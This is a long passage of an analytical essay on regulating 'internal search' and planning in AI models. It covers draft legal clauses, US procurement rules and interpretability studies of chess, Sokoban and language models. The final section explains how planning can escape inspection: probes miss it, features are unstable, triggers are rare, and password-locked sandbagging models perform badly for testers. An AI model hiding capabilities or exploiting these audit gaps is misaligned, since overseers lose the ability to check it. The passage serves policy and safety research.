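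The Code's provisions on access would be more useful to someone drafting a ban. Signatories agree to give their evaluation teams access, "as appropriate", to activations and chains of thought, and to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally take part as well, but a developer that looks for qualified ones and finds none may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. An inspector checking for internal search would need much the same access, but as a right that did not depend on the developer's view of what was appropriate.

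### A legal ceiling on agency

Boddy and Joseph would go much further than assessment and write a numerical ceiling on "agency" into law. It would limit a model's preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, each measured with a probe.

The measuring method comes from earlier work by Chen and colleagues on chatbots. They trained probes to read what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status, and let the user change those inferences with sliders. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for the model's own agency. They would run a model through multi-step scenarios, train one probe to read, say, persistence, and use another to find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to more of it. At chosen layers, the system would then replace each set of activations h with

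h + αv,

with a controller setting the size of α. An α of 1 or −1 would shift the reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of test scenarios.

A regulator could set different limits for different sectors. In Boddy and Joseph's example, an agent running critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, because operators want it to keep working. A research assistant might have more independence. They also suggest that insurers could base premiums on readings of these properties.

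Boddy and Joseph have not tested any of this, and there are reasons to doubt that success with user attributes will carry over. A researcher can check a probe's reading of a user's age against the user's true age, but there is no true score for persistence, so somebody would have to decide which scenarios show persistence and how much. The controller also adjusts the activations until the probe gives the permitted reading, so an inspector who used the same probe would get that reading whether or not the model behaved any differently. The inspector would need an independent probe or a test of behaviour.

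The legal form is still attractive, and a drafter could borrow it by replacing "agency" with "search". If the rule required a model to score below 0.4 on a named probe, a developer would know the exact limit. But the rule would be this clear because it prohibited a probe score rather than search itself.

### Three sample clauses

Suppose a drafter writes three alternative clauses that all define "internal search" as comparing candidate actions or plans within a trained network's activations and selecting among them by a score.

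- **Flat ban:** "No person may supply a model that performs internal search."
- **Design duty:** "A developer must not design or train a model for the purpose of producing internal search."
- **Knowledge warranty:** "The developer warrants that it has run the tests in Schedule 1 and knows of no internal search in the model."

The Commission's minimax chess program falls outside all three because it has no trained network. Four other products are less simple, and three of them resemble examples in the Commission's guidelines.

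A spam filter trained on emails that people labelled gives each new email a score. Its developer skipped the Schedule 1 tests because he thought they were pointless for a filter. A timetable solver for operating theatres uses ordinary search code, plus a small network that has learned which partial timetables look promising. A robot arm learned to grasp objects by trial and error, with a reward for each success. It passed the Schedule 1 tests, but two years after the sale a university laboratory discovered that its network compares several reaching movements before each grasp.

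The fourth product is a large language model. Its developer rewarded it for completing long tasks, and a project memo gives the aim as "better planning". The Schedule 1 tests found no sign of internal search or planning, but one of the developer's researchers tried a different probe and reported a possible sign of internal planning.

| Product | Flat ban | Design duty | Knowledge warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
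| Spam filter | Complies, on any sensible reading | Complies | Breach |
| Timetable solver | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Robot arm | Breach | Complies | Complies |
| Language model | Nobody knows | Arguable | Depends on whose knowledge counts |

Under the flat ban, the robot arm was illegal from the day it was sold, although nobody knew it for two years. The developer is in breach, and so is any distributor that resold the arm, even one that never saw the training process. The language model may also be illegal, but no one can tell, so the result of a prosecution would depend on what each side had to prove.

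A court would also have to decide how literally to read the definition. A prosecutor could argue that the spam filter meets the definition because it compares two candidate actions, blocking and delivering, and selects one by a score. Most judges would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would outlaw nearly every classifier and because they tend to resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour in criminal cases. The argument is harder to reject for a network that compares four moves, like the distance rule on the grid.

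Under the design duty, the evidence would come from the company's emails, reward settings and project plans, which investigators can read much more easily than a network's weights. The developer of the language model would answer that "better planning" meant planning in the written chain of thought, and a court would look at what the company rewarded. If the reward depended only on finishing the task, the evidence would support both sides. The robot arm's developer does not breach the duty, because it wanted a good grasp and did not care how the network produced one.

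This is a serious gap, because the original worry was about search that arises without anyone wanting it. A drafter could try to close it by replacing "for the purpose of" with "knowing that training is likely to produce". But the theoretical argument that varied tasks favour search is public, so that wording could put the developer of almost any general-purpose model in breach. It would also give developers a reason to avoid mentioning planning in their memos.

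The knowledge warranty gives the strangest results. The only clear breach involves the harmless spam filter, whose developer promised to run some tests and did not. The buyer of the robot arm has no claim, because the developer ran the tests and knew of nothing. In the language model case, a court would have to decide whether a company knows what one of its researchers suspects. Commercial contracts often name the people whose knowledge counts. If this one names only the chief executive and the head of safety, and the report never reached either of them, the company has probably kept its promise.

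If the warranty covered only what the developer knows, the developer would benefit from not looking for internal search or planning. The compulsory tests make it look in the places that Schedule 1 specifies, but it can still avoid looking anywhere else. The buyer could add a duty to disclose every other result, but companies might respond by discouraging research that could produce such results.

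### Vagueness and fair notice

American courts strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime and estimate how risky it was, and they had been unable to find a consistent way to do this. European courts apply a related principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what the law will punish.

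If the flat ban were a criminal law, defendants could raise this challenge wherever experts disagree about what counts as comparing candidates. They would cite the incompatible definitions of an optimizer as evidence of that disagreement.

Courts accept more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), a shop challenged a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that businesses can read the law in advance and ask officials about doubtful cases, that civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones, and that requiring intent can make up for some vagueness. The design duty has much in common with that rule, since it applies to companies with lawyers, it depends on purpose, and a regulator could offer rulings before training begins.

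The regulator would still have to announce its standard before a model goes on sale. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Supreme Court set aside decisions against television broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy after the broadcasts. Interpretability methods change quickly, so a regulator enforcing the flat ban would often want to revise its test, but it could not fairly fine a developer for failing a test that did not exist when the model went on sale.

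The vagueness doctrine doesn't protect a developer against a fact it can't discover. In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a statute is vague when it is unclear what the incriminating fact is, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. A flat ban with a precise enough definition might therefore survive a vagueness challenge even if no developer could check whether its own model complied. The robot arm's developer could then argue only that it is unfair to punish someone who took every known precaution.

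Legislators sometimes accept that unfairness. They can hold a company liable for contaminated food even if it did not know about the contamination. But a food company can reliably reduce the risk by testing for bacteria and improving its hygiene. A developer subject to the flat ban has no comparably reliable precaution except restricting the kinds of network it builds. If legislators want that restriction, enacting it directly would give developers much fairer notice.

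Drafters could also write the test into the offence, so that a model is illegal if it scores above a published threshold on a published probe. This solves the notice problem. But the robot arm, which passed its tests, would be legal despite the search inside it, and developers would have an incentive to train models to pass that particular probe.

### What a contract can settle

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, so courts worry less about whether a stranger could have understood the terms. A hospital and a developer can define "internal search" as whatever a specified probe detects on a specified set of scheduling problems. They can appoint an auditor and agree to accept its finding, even if another laboratory would reach a different one. Courts generally enforce such agreements between commercial parties.

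A developer can also warrant that the model contains no internal search, rather than only that it knows of none. If the warranty turns out to be false, the developer owes the agreed compensation, however careful and honest it was. Nobody has to be able to verify the claim at signing. The warranty works rather like insurance, with the developer carrying the risk.

How much protection the hospital gets depends on whether anyone is likely to discover a breach. Suppose the agreed payment is £500,000, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model contains internal search. If it also thinks that an auditor would find the search only one time in ten, the promise has an expected cost to the developer of

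0.3 × 0.1 × £500,000 = £15,000.

On a large sale, a developer might give this warranty without changing anything about the model. If auditors could find the search nine times in ten, the expected cost would be £135,000, and the developer would have a reason to investigate before signing. So a developer's willingness to sign may show only that it doubts anyone will find the search. The hospital could demand a much larger payment to compensate, but English and American courts refuse to enforce sums that serve only to punish.

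Contracts have other limits. Patients are usually not parties to the contract, and money paid to the hospital does not undo an injury. A small buyer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A national government has more bargaining power than any hospital, and the United States has recently used that power to demand that language models have a property nobody has defined well.

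### How "unbiased" became a documentation duty

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the order, developers also "shall not intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. The order combines a flat requirement about the model with something like the design duty.

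Neither part came with a way to measure neutrality. The White House budget office (OMB) had to turn the order into instructions for purchasing officers, and its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) does so mainly by listing documents to request. An agency has to ask for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs, which can be as simple as an email inbox. For more sensitive uses, it can also ask about training, system prompts and the results of bias tests. The agency should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted this shift from neutrality to disclosure in the title of its client alert, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House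 Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause in May 2026 that shows the result in detail. The clause retains one flat promise that the contractor "will ensure" that default answers do not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. It also sets duties that a contractor can more easily perform. The contractor must warrant that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. It must also test for bias, document known limitations and repeat the checks every year. The bias tests include prompt pairs, in which testers ask the model matching questions about opposing political sides and compare the answers.

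If the government reasonably decides that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it can send a notice, and the contractor then has a period to present and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The government can withhold payment or suspend functions under the clause only after that period. A contractor that responds to a biased answer with a convincing plan and more testing is therefore unlikely to face serious consequences.

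The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went through several drafts of its own clause. The March 2026 version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. The government could test a model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. If it ended the contract over bias, the contractor owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap. The draft also came fairly close to addressing planning, because it required systems that used reasoning or agentic processes to summarise their intermediate steps. A buyer could learn something about written planning from such a summary, but it could easily leave out anything that happened only in the activations.

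Contractors objected that they could not promise what they did not control, since many of them resell models or build products on models that other companies trained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that one industry coalition told the agency that such contractors cannot generally guarantee neutrality or compel disclosure of intermediate steps. Palantir, which supplies data software to the government, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's AI does. The distributor of the robot arm would make the same complaint about the flat ban.

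The GSA softened much of this. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added a chance to fix problems before termination and a cap on decommissioning costs. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that by October the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The cap on decommissioning costs is 25% of the affected order. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias, and it can suspend the model at any time.

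That right to suspend is an ordinary commercial term in a contract, though it would raise fair-notice questions if it carried a criminal penalty. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors must show that they comply with the clause as a whole through subcontract terms, written statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks.

The order and the budget office's memo both remain in force, though the memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20, 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for applying the order and memo and told its purchasing officers that compliance is mandatory. The GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

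A federal requirement of "no internal search" would probably also rely on vendors' documents, which would be less useful because they are harder to check. An official who doubts a vendor's documents about political bias can test the model with a few prompt pairs and read the answers. To check a document about internal search, the official would need access to the network itself, but OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that make vendors disclose model weights.

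## Finding search and planning inside neural networks

An official with full access to a network's weights and activations could look for search or planning in it with three main kinds of tool: probes, interventions and circuit tracing. Researchers have used these tools to find look-ahead in a chess network, plans in a network that plays a puzzle game, and rhymes chosen in advance in a commercial language model. The working definition of search requires a set of candidates, a score for each and a selection among them, and researchers have come close to showing all three only in the puzzle network.

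### Probes

To build a probe for planning, a researcher runs the network many times and records the activations at one point inside it, along with what the network later does. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the later behaviour from the activations, and tests it on new examples.

The usual probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, then it picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful one might compute the future moves itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. For the same reason, they often train an identical probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and check that it does much worse.

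A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the future, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but printing them takes no planning.

### Interventions

An intervention changes a network's activations while it runs, to test whether the output changes too. Ablation sets some activations to zero. Steering adds a pattern linked to a concept, such as "push the box left", to the activations. Boddy and Joseph would use steering to control agency.

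Activation patching is more precise. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one small but important way, such as two chess positions identical except for one pawn, and runs the network on both. The researcher then runs it on the original position again, but replaces the activations at one chosen place in the network with those from the altered position. If the network's preferred move changes, that place held information the network was using.

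This fixes the main weakness of probes, but it doesn't show how the network computed the information or whether it rejected any alternatives. A very strong intervention can also break the network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that pushing activations too hard could make their network act at random.

### Circuit tracing

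Circuit tracing tries to produce something like a wiring diagram of how a language model gets from a prompt to an output. A single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first train an auxiliary model, called a transcoder, to re-express the activations as a much longer list of "features". Almost all features are zero at any moment, and many have a recognizable meaning; one might be active only on text about rabbits, for example. The researchers label features by looking at the text that activates them most. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and draw the strongest links between the prompt and the output.

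The diagram describes the auxiliary model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each diagram also covers just one prompt.

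### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that pairs a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and picks a move in a single pass. It still plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

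The team wanted positions that would be hard to solve by habit. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team guessed that it would store a future move on the square where the piece lands. They tested this by patching one square's activations at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's later move (the rook's, in this puzzle) cut the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role cut the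 log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. It often carried information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. Zeroing a single number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe located the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

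So the network contains information about the future and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search, so their evidence is incomplete under the working definition.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a chess network compares candidate moves. He used 609 puzzles and concentrated on positions with two about equally good continuations, between which the network was evenly split. Patching the network's activations at the square where a later move in one continuation lands often made the network more likely to start the other. This is some evidence that the two continuations compete and that the choice between them depends on where each leads. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but he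 says he cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

A later result complicates regulating by mechanism. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers had shifted toward safer play. When the researchers steered against that shift, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

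The network also estimates each side's chances, and in 97% of these puzzles that estimate favoured the abandoned move. The network therefore had good candidate moves and a good way to score them, but did not use the scores to choose its move. A court applying a ban on internal search would have to decide whether a network "performs" search if its final choice does not depend on the result.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

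Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push may make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or search routine. It solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move. This looked like planning, but the evidence came only from the network's behaviour.

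The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. To make the network wait, the researchers show it the same board repeatedly and ignore the moves it picks. With six of these "thinking steps", its success rate on the puzzles rose by 4.7%.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning before they looked for it. To qualify, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained a probe for each square of the board to read whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. Over five thinking steps, these routes predicted the network's later actions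 steadily better.

To test whether the network acted on these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short path and a long one, and steered the activations toward the long path. When they steered the last layer, the network took the long path in 98.8% of trials where the path was for the player and 80.6% where it was for a box. Steering with random patterns succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of these trials, respectively. This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans was weaker, consisting of examples in which a route ran into a problem and a better one replaced it.

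Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions about plans on harder levels, where their probe predicted box movements about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also explained why the network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. It had apparently learned during training to use the extra steps for planning. Its plan improved faster than usual during these circles, and giving it six thinking steps beforehand removed about three quarters of the early ones.

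But in 2024 the same team tentatively reported that the network did not search. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, and they saw no sign that the network held two complete plans at once.

A year later, several of them reversed this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They went beyond probes and read part of the algorithm from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that the box or player there will move in a particular direction. Erasing what those 59 grids had stored from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

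The algorithm they describe goes like this:

1. The network marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. On each run through the layers, it extends the pieces forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes pull the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers survives.

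The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which one route suppresses the other, both stayed.

This finding meets the mechanistic definition better than any other here. The pieces of route are the candidates, the numbers are their scores, and the suppression selects among them. The 2025 paper calls the network an agentic mesa-optimizer and says this settles whether such optimizers exist. That seems a fair reading, although the score is unusual. Each step reduced the reward in training, but the network's numbers don't get lower for longer routes. Short routes tend to be selected because they connect first. The breadth-first search on the four-by-four grid favors short routes in the same indirect way.

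The account is also incomplete, because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 grids. They did find the main mechanisms again in four other networks they trained separately.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

An earlier claim to have found learned optimization concerned a different process, in which language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposed that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, learns to do this by running gradient descent itself on those examples.

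A small case shows why this is possible. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. An ordinary program could fit a rule y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking one step of size η to reduce half the squared error on the examples. The step gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

With η = 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and the prediction is 6. A simplified attention layer also computes the right-hand side of the formula. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, uses the results to weight the examples' outputs, and adds up the weighted outputs. One layer can therefore do one step of gradient descent, and more layers can do more steps. The paper reports strong evidence that transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn this solution.

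Other researchers agree that transformers do something like optimization but disagree about the method. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and typically needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) finds a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step to suit the data. It also notes that it is hard even to define mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. All of this work concerns models trained on regression problems, so it doesn't establish what a commercial chatbot does with the examples in its prompt.

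This probably doesn't count as search, because gradient descent improves one candidate rule and never compares several. In the one-step case, the process reduces to a weighted sum in which the error, the supposed objective, doesn't appear as a separate quantity. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) add that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. But some researchers call this process mesa-optimization, so a ban on learned optimization would have to state whether it covers learning from examples in a prompt.

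### Planned words in language models

The best-known finding in a commercial model concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

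These features also shaped the words in between. The "rabbit" feature promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing the feature made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the team inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planned words in the others, or the model may not always plan.

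The model had two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and used one of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. The evidence doesn't go much further, because both words could become active simply because they rhyme with "grab it", and nobody has shown that the model estimated how well each line would turn out. The model chose a goal and worked toward it, which is more than just having information about the future but less than what the Sokoban network does.

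Follow-up studies on models with public weights found much less planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The model improvised on a poem task where Claude had planned, but planned on some programming tasks. It sometimes planned toward a wrong answer, and the study found no clear rule for when it planned.

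Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with patching on the same couplet task, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than a probe one word later. They then replaced the line-break activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The patch had almost no effect on every other model, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

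An inspector using only the probe would have reported planning in all three families, while one using patching would have reported it in a single model. Even in that model, patching one attention head at a time showed nothing, but patching five together switched the rhyme 46% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test. The model must internally represent a future word, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word and to prepare a suitable context for it. They applied this test to five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" because the next word should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it worse at this. When a model chose the wrong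 article, strengthening the same features fivefold often corrected it.

That plan extends one word beyond the next. The models did much worse on couplets. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest of the five models rarely plans several words ahead.

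All these models are much smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, and both studies found that signs of planning increase with model size. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that reinforcement learning encourages planning, because a model trained that way has to continue from its own earlier words, whereas ordinary training always supplies the correct ones.

One recent case shows that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee internal search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained with reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. The model wrote out plans of the form "if I go here, the opponent must block there" and played the best move, but the same text misdescribed the pieces on the board. The paper concludes that this fits the use of cues in the prompt better than an internal search of the real position. Written planning would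 therefore be poor evidence of internal planning in a legal test.

In recent work, the clearest signs of candidates come from models trained on path-finding. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations held about a correct route that it did not take. The activations held 7.6 times as much information about that route as about an unrelated decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. Like a probe's accuracy, this measures information, so it doesn't show that the model used the alternative route.

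*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) intervened on models built for latent reasoning, which pass activations back to themselves, and found that the intermediate states carried the variables of a forward search from one step to the next. The models learned to do this without being shown step-by-step solutions, and what they learned also worked on problems deeper than those in training.

Theory suggests that such searches could extend many steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. It also proves that gradient-based training can find this construction, given suitable written-out examples. The proof covers training under chosen conditions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this construction.

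### What made detection possible

The successful studies had advantages that an inspector would often lack. The Sokoban network was small enough for researchers to examine all 96 grids by hand. Language models need automated tools, and Ma and Rui say that training the transcoders is effectively a second training run. According to Hanna and Ameisen, circuit studies of open models with more than eight billion weights are still rare.

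The researchers also knew the right answers. Every chess puzzle came with its best line of play, so Jenner and colleagues knew which future move to look for. They discarded puzzles the network failed to solve, because it might have been looking ahead along a different line, and they couldn't have shown this without knowing which line it was. Rhymes are nearly as convenient, since anyone can tell which sounds fit at the end of the second line.

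Most important, the researchers had a specific guess about where a plan would be and what it would look like. The chess and Sokoban networks store information square by square, so there was an obvious place to look for a future move. In a couplet, the line break is a natural place to choose a rhyme. The hospital's scheduling model has no board or line break, and many different timetables would be acceptable. An inspector would first have to guess how the model's activations represent a half-finished timetable.

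## Why finding no search does not certify its absence

In 2024, the Sokoban network would have been wrongly certified as having no internal search, based on the first study of it. The investigators had trained the network themselves and could read every weight, but several of them found the search only a year later.

One example is enough to show that a network searches, but certifying that it doesn't requires covering every part of the network, every input it may receive in use, and every form that search could take. The chess researchers found good evidence of look-ahead by patching one square at one layer. If the patch had changed nothing, they would have learned only that this square, at this layer, in these puzzles, did not carry the information they were looking for.

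Failing to find planning in a model is evidence that the model doesn't plan. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the inspector was to find planning if it was there, and an inspector can miss it in several ways.

### How a planning model can pass

A probe can detect only what a researcher trained it to detect. Suppose an inspector of the hospital's scheduling model trains a probe to read which operation the model will put first in each theatre. The model might instead plan by choosing which theatre to keep free for emergencies and then filling in the rest. The probe could then do no better than chance, and the inspector would report no sign of planning.

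Feature methods, such as the one behind circuit tracing, need less guesswork in advance but can also miss things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for that word activated instead. A feature labelled "comparing plans" could likewise stay inactive whenever the plans concerned operating theatres.

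The lists of features are also unstable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, several times on the same models from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most in one run had no match in another, so two inspectors who each trained their own autoencoder and checked its top 50 features would be checking almost entirely different things.

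Feature methods also leave part of the computation unexplained. Researchers usually score an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it can rebuild from its features, but Delisle and Tan found that this score can make an autoencoder look much better than it is. In many language models a few activations are enormous, so nearly all the variation lies along a single direction. An autoencoder that rebuilds this direction well gets an almost perfect score however badly it rebuilds the rest. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

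Circuit tracing has a similar gap. In one 18-layer model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 39% of the traced influence between prompt and output ran through error terms, which stand for whatever the tool failed to reproduce. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for circuit tracing, reports a score that implies about 20% for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The survey warns against averaging percentages of variation and percentages of influence into one "unexplained share", because they measure different things. The error terms also differ from prompt to prompt. Hanna and Ameisen point out that their substitute model behaves identically to the original only on the input they built it for.

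The size of an unexplained remainder is a poor guide to its importance. The survey describes an experiment that split a model's internal pattern for a concept into two parts, the smaller of which accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping the smaller part for the corresponding part of another concept put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the larger part was swapped. The share that today's tools leave out could therefore easily contain a planning mechanism.

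Some mechanisms may be active only on rare inputs. If a model plans on one input in a million, an inspector who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of never triggering the planning. For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the inspector would need about three million inputs, and the test would still have to detect it. Random sampling is practically useless against a deliberate trigger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes models that researchers trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password sees only the poor performance.

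Finally, the model may change after the inspection. Developers and customers often fine-tune models, training them a little further on new examples. When Taylor and colleagues trained their underperforming models on a single correct answer from the test in question, all of them recovered their full performance. Because these models already had the ability, the result shows that very little training can switch on something dormant, not that one example can create planning. A certificate would have to identify the exact weights it covered, and it would lapse when anyone changed them.

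### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean test result should lower the probability that a model plans internally. Call that probability p before the test. Suppose the test detects planning in 80% of models that plan, and raises a false alarm in 5% of models that don't. A clean result then comes from 20% of the planners and 95% of the others, so

P(plans | clean result) = 0.20p / (0.20p + 0.95(1 − p)).

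If p is 50%, this is 0.10 / 0.575, or about 17%. If p is 90%, it is 0.18 / 0.275, or about 65%. The last column of this table shows the results for a test that has the same false alarm rate but detects planning only 40% of the time.

| Probability of planning before the test | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% |
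| 90% | 65% | 85% |

A positive result from the better test would raise the probability of planning from 50% to 94%, so the same test can be good at detecting planning but poor at ruling it out.

The starting probability that a model plans internally matters a great deal. For a spam filter it is low, and a clean result lowers it further. It is probably much higher for a large general-purpose model, since such models face varied tasks and signs of planning tend to increase with size. A regulator who started at 90% and wanted to get below 1% would need a test that caught about 99.9% of models that plan.

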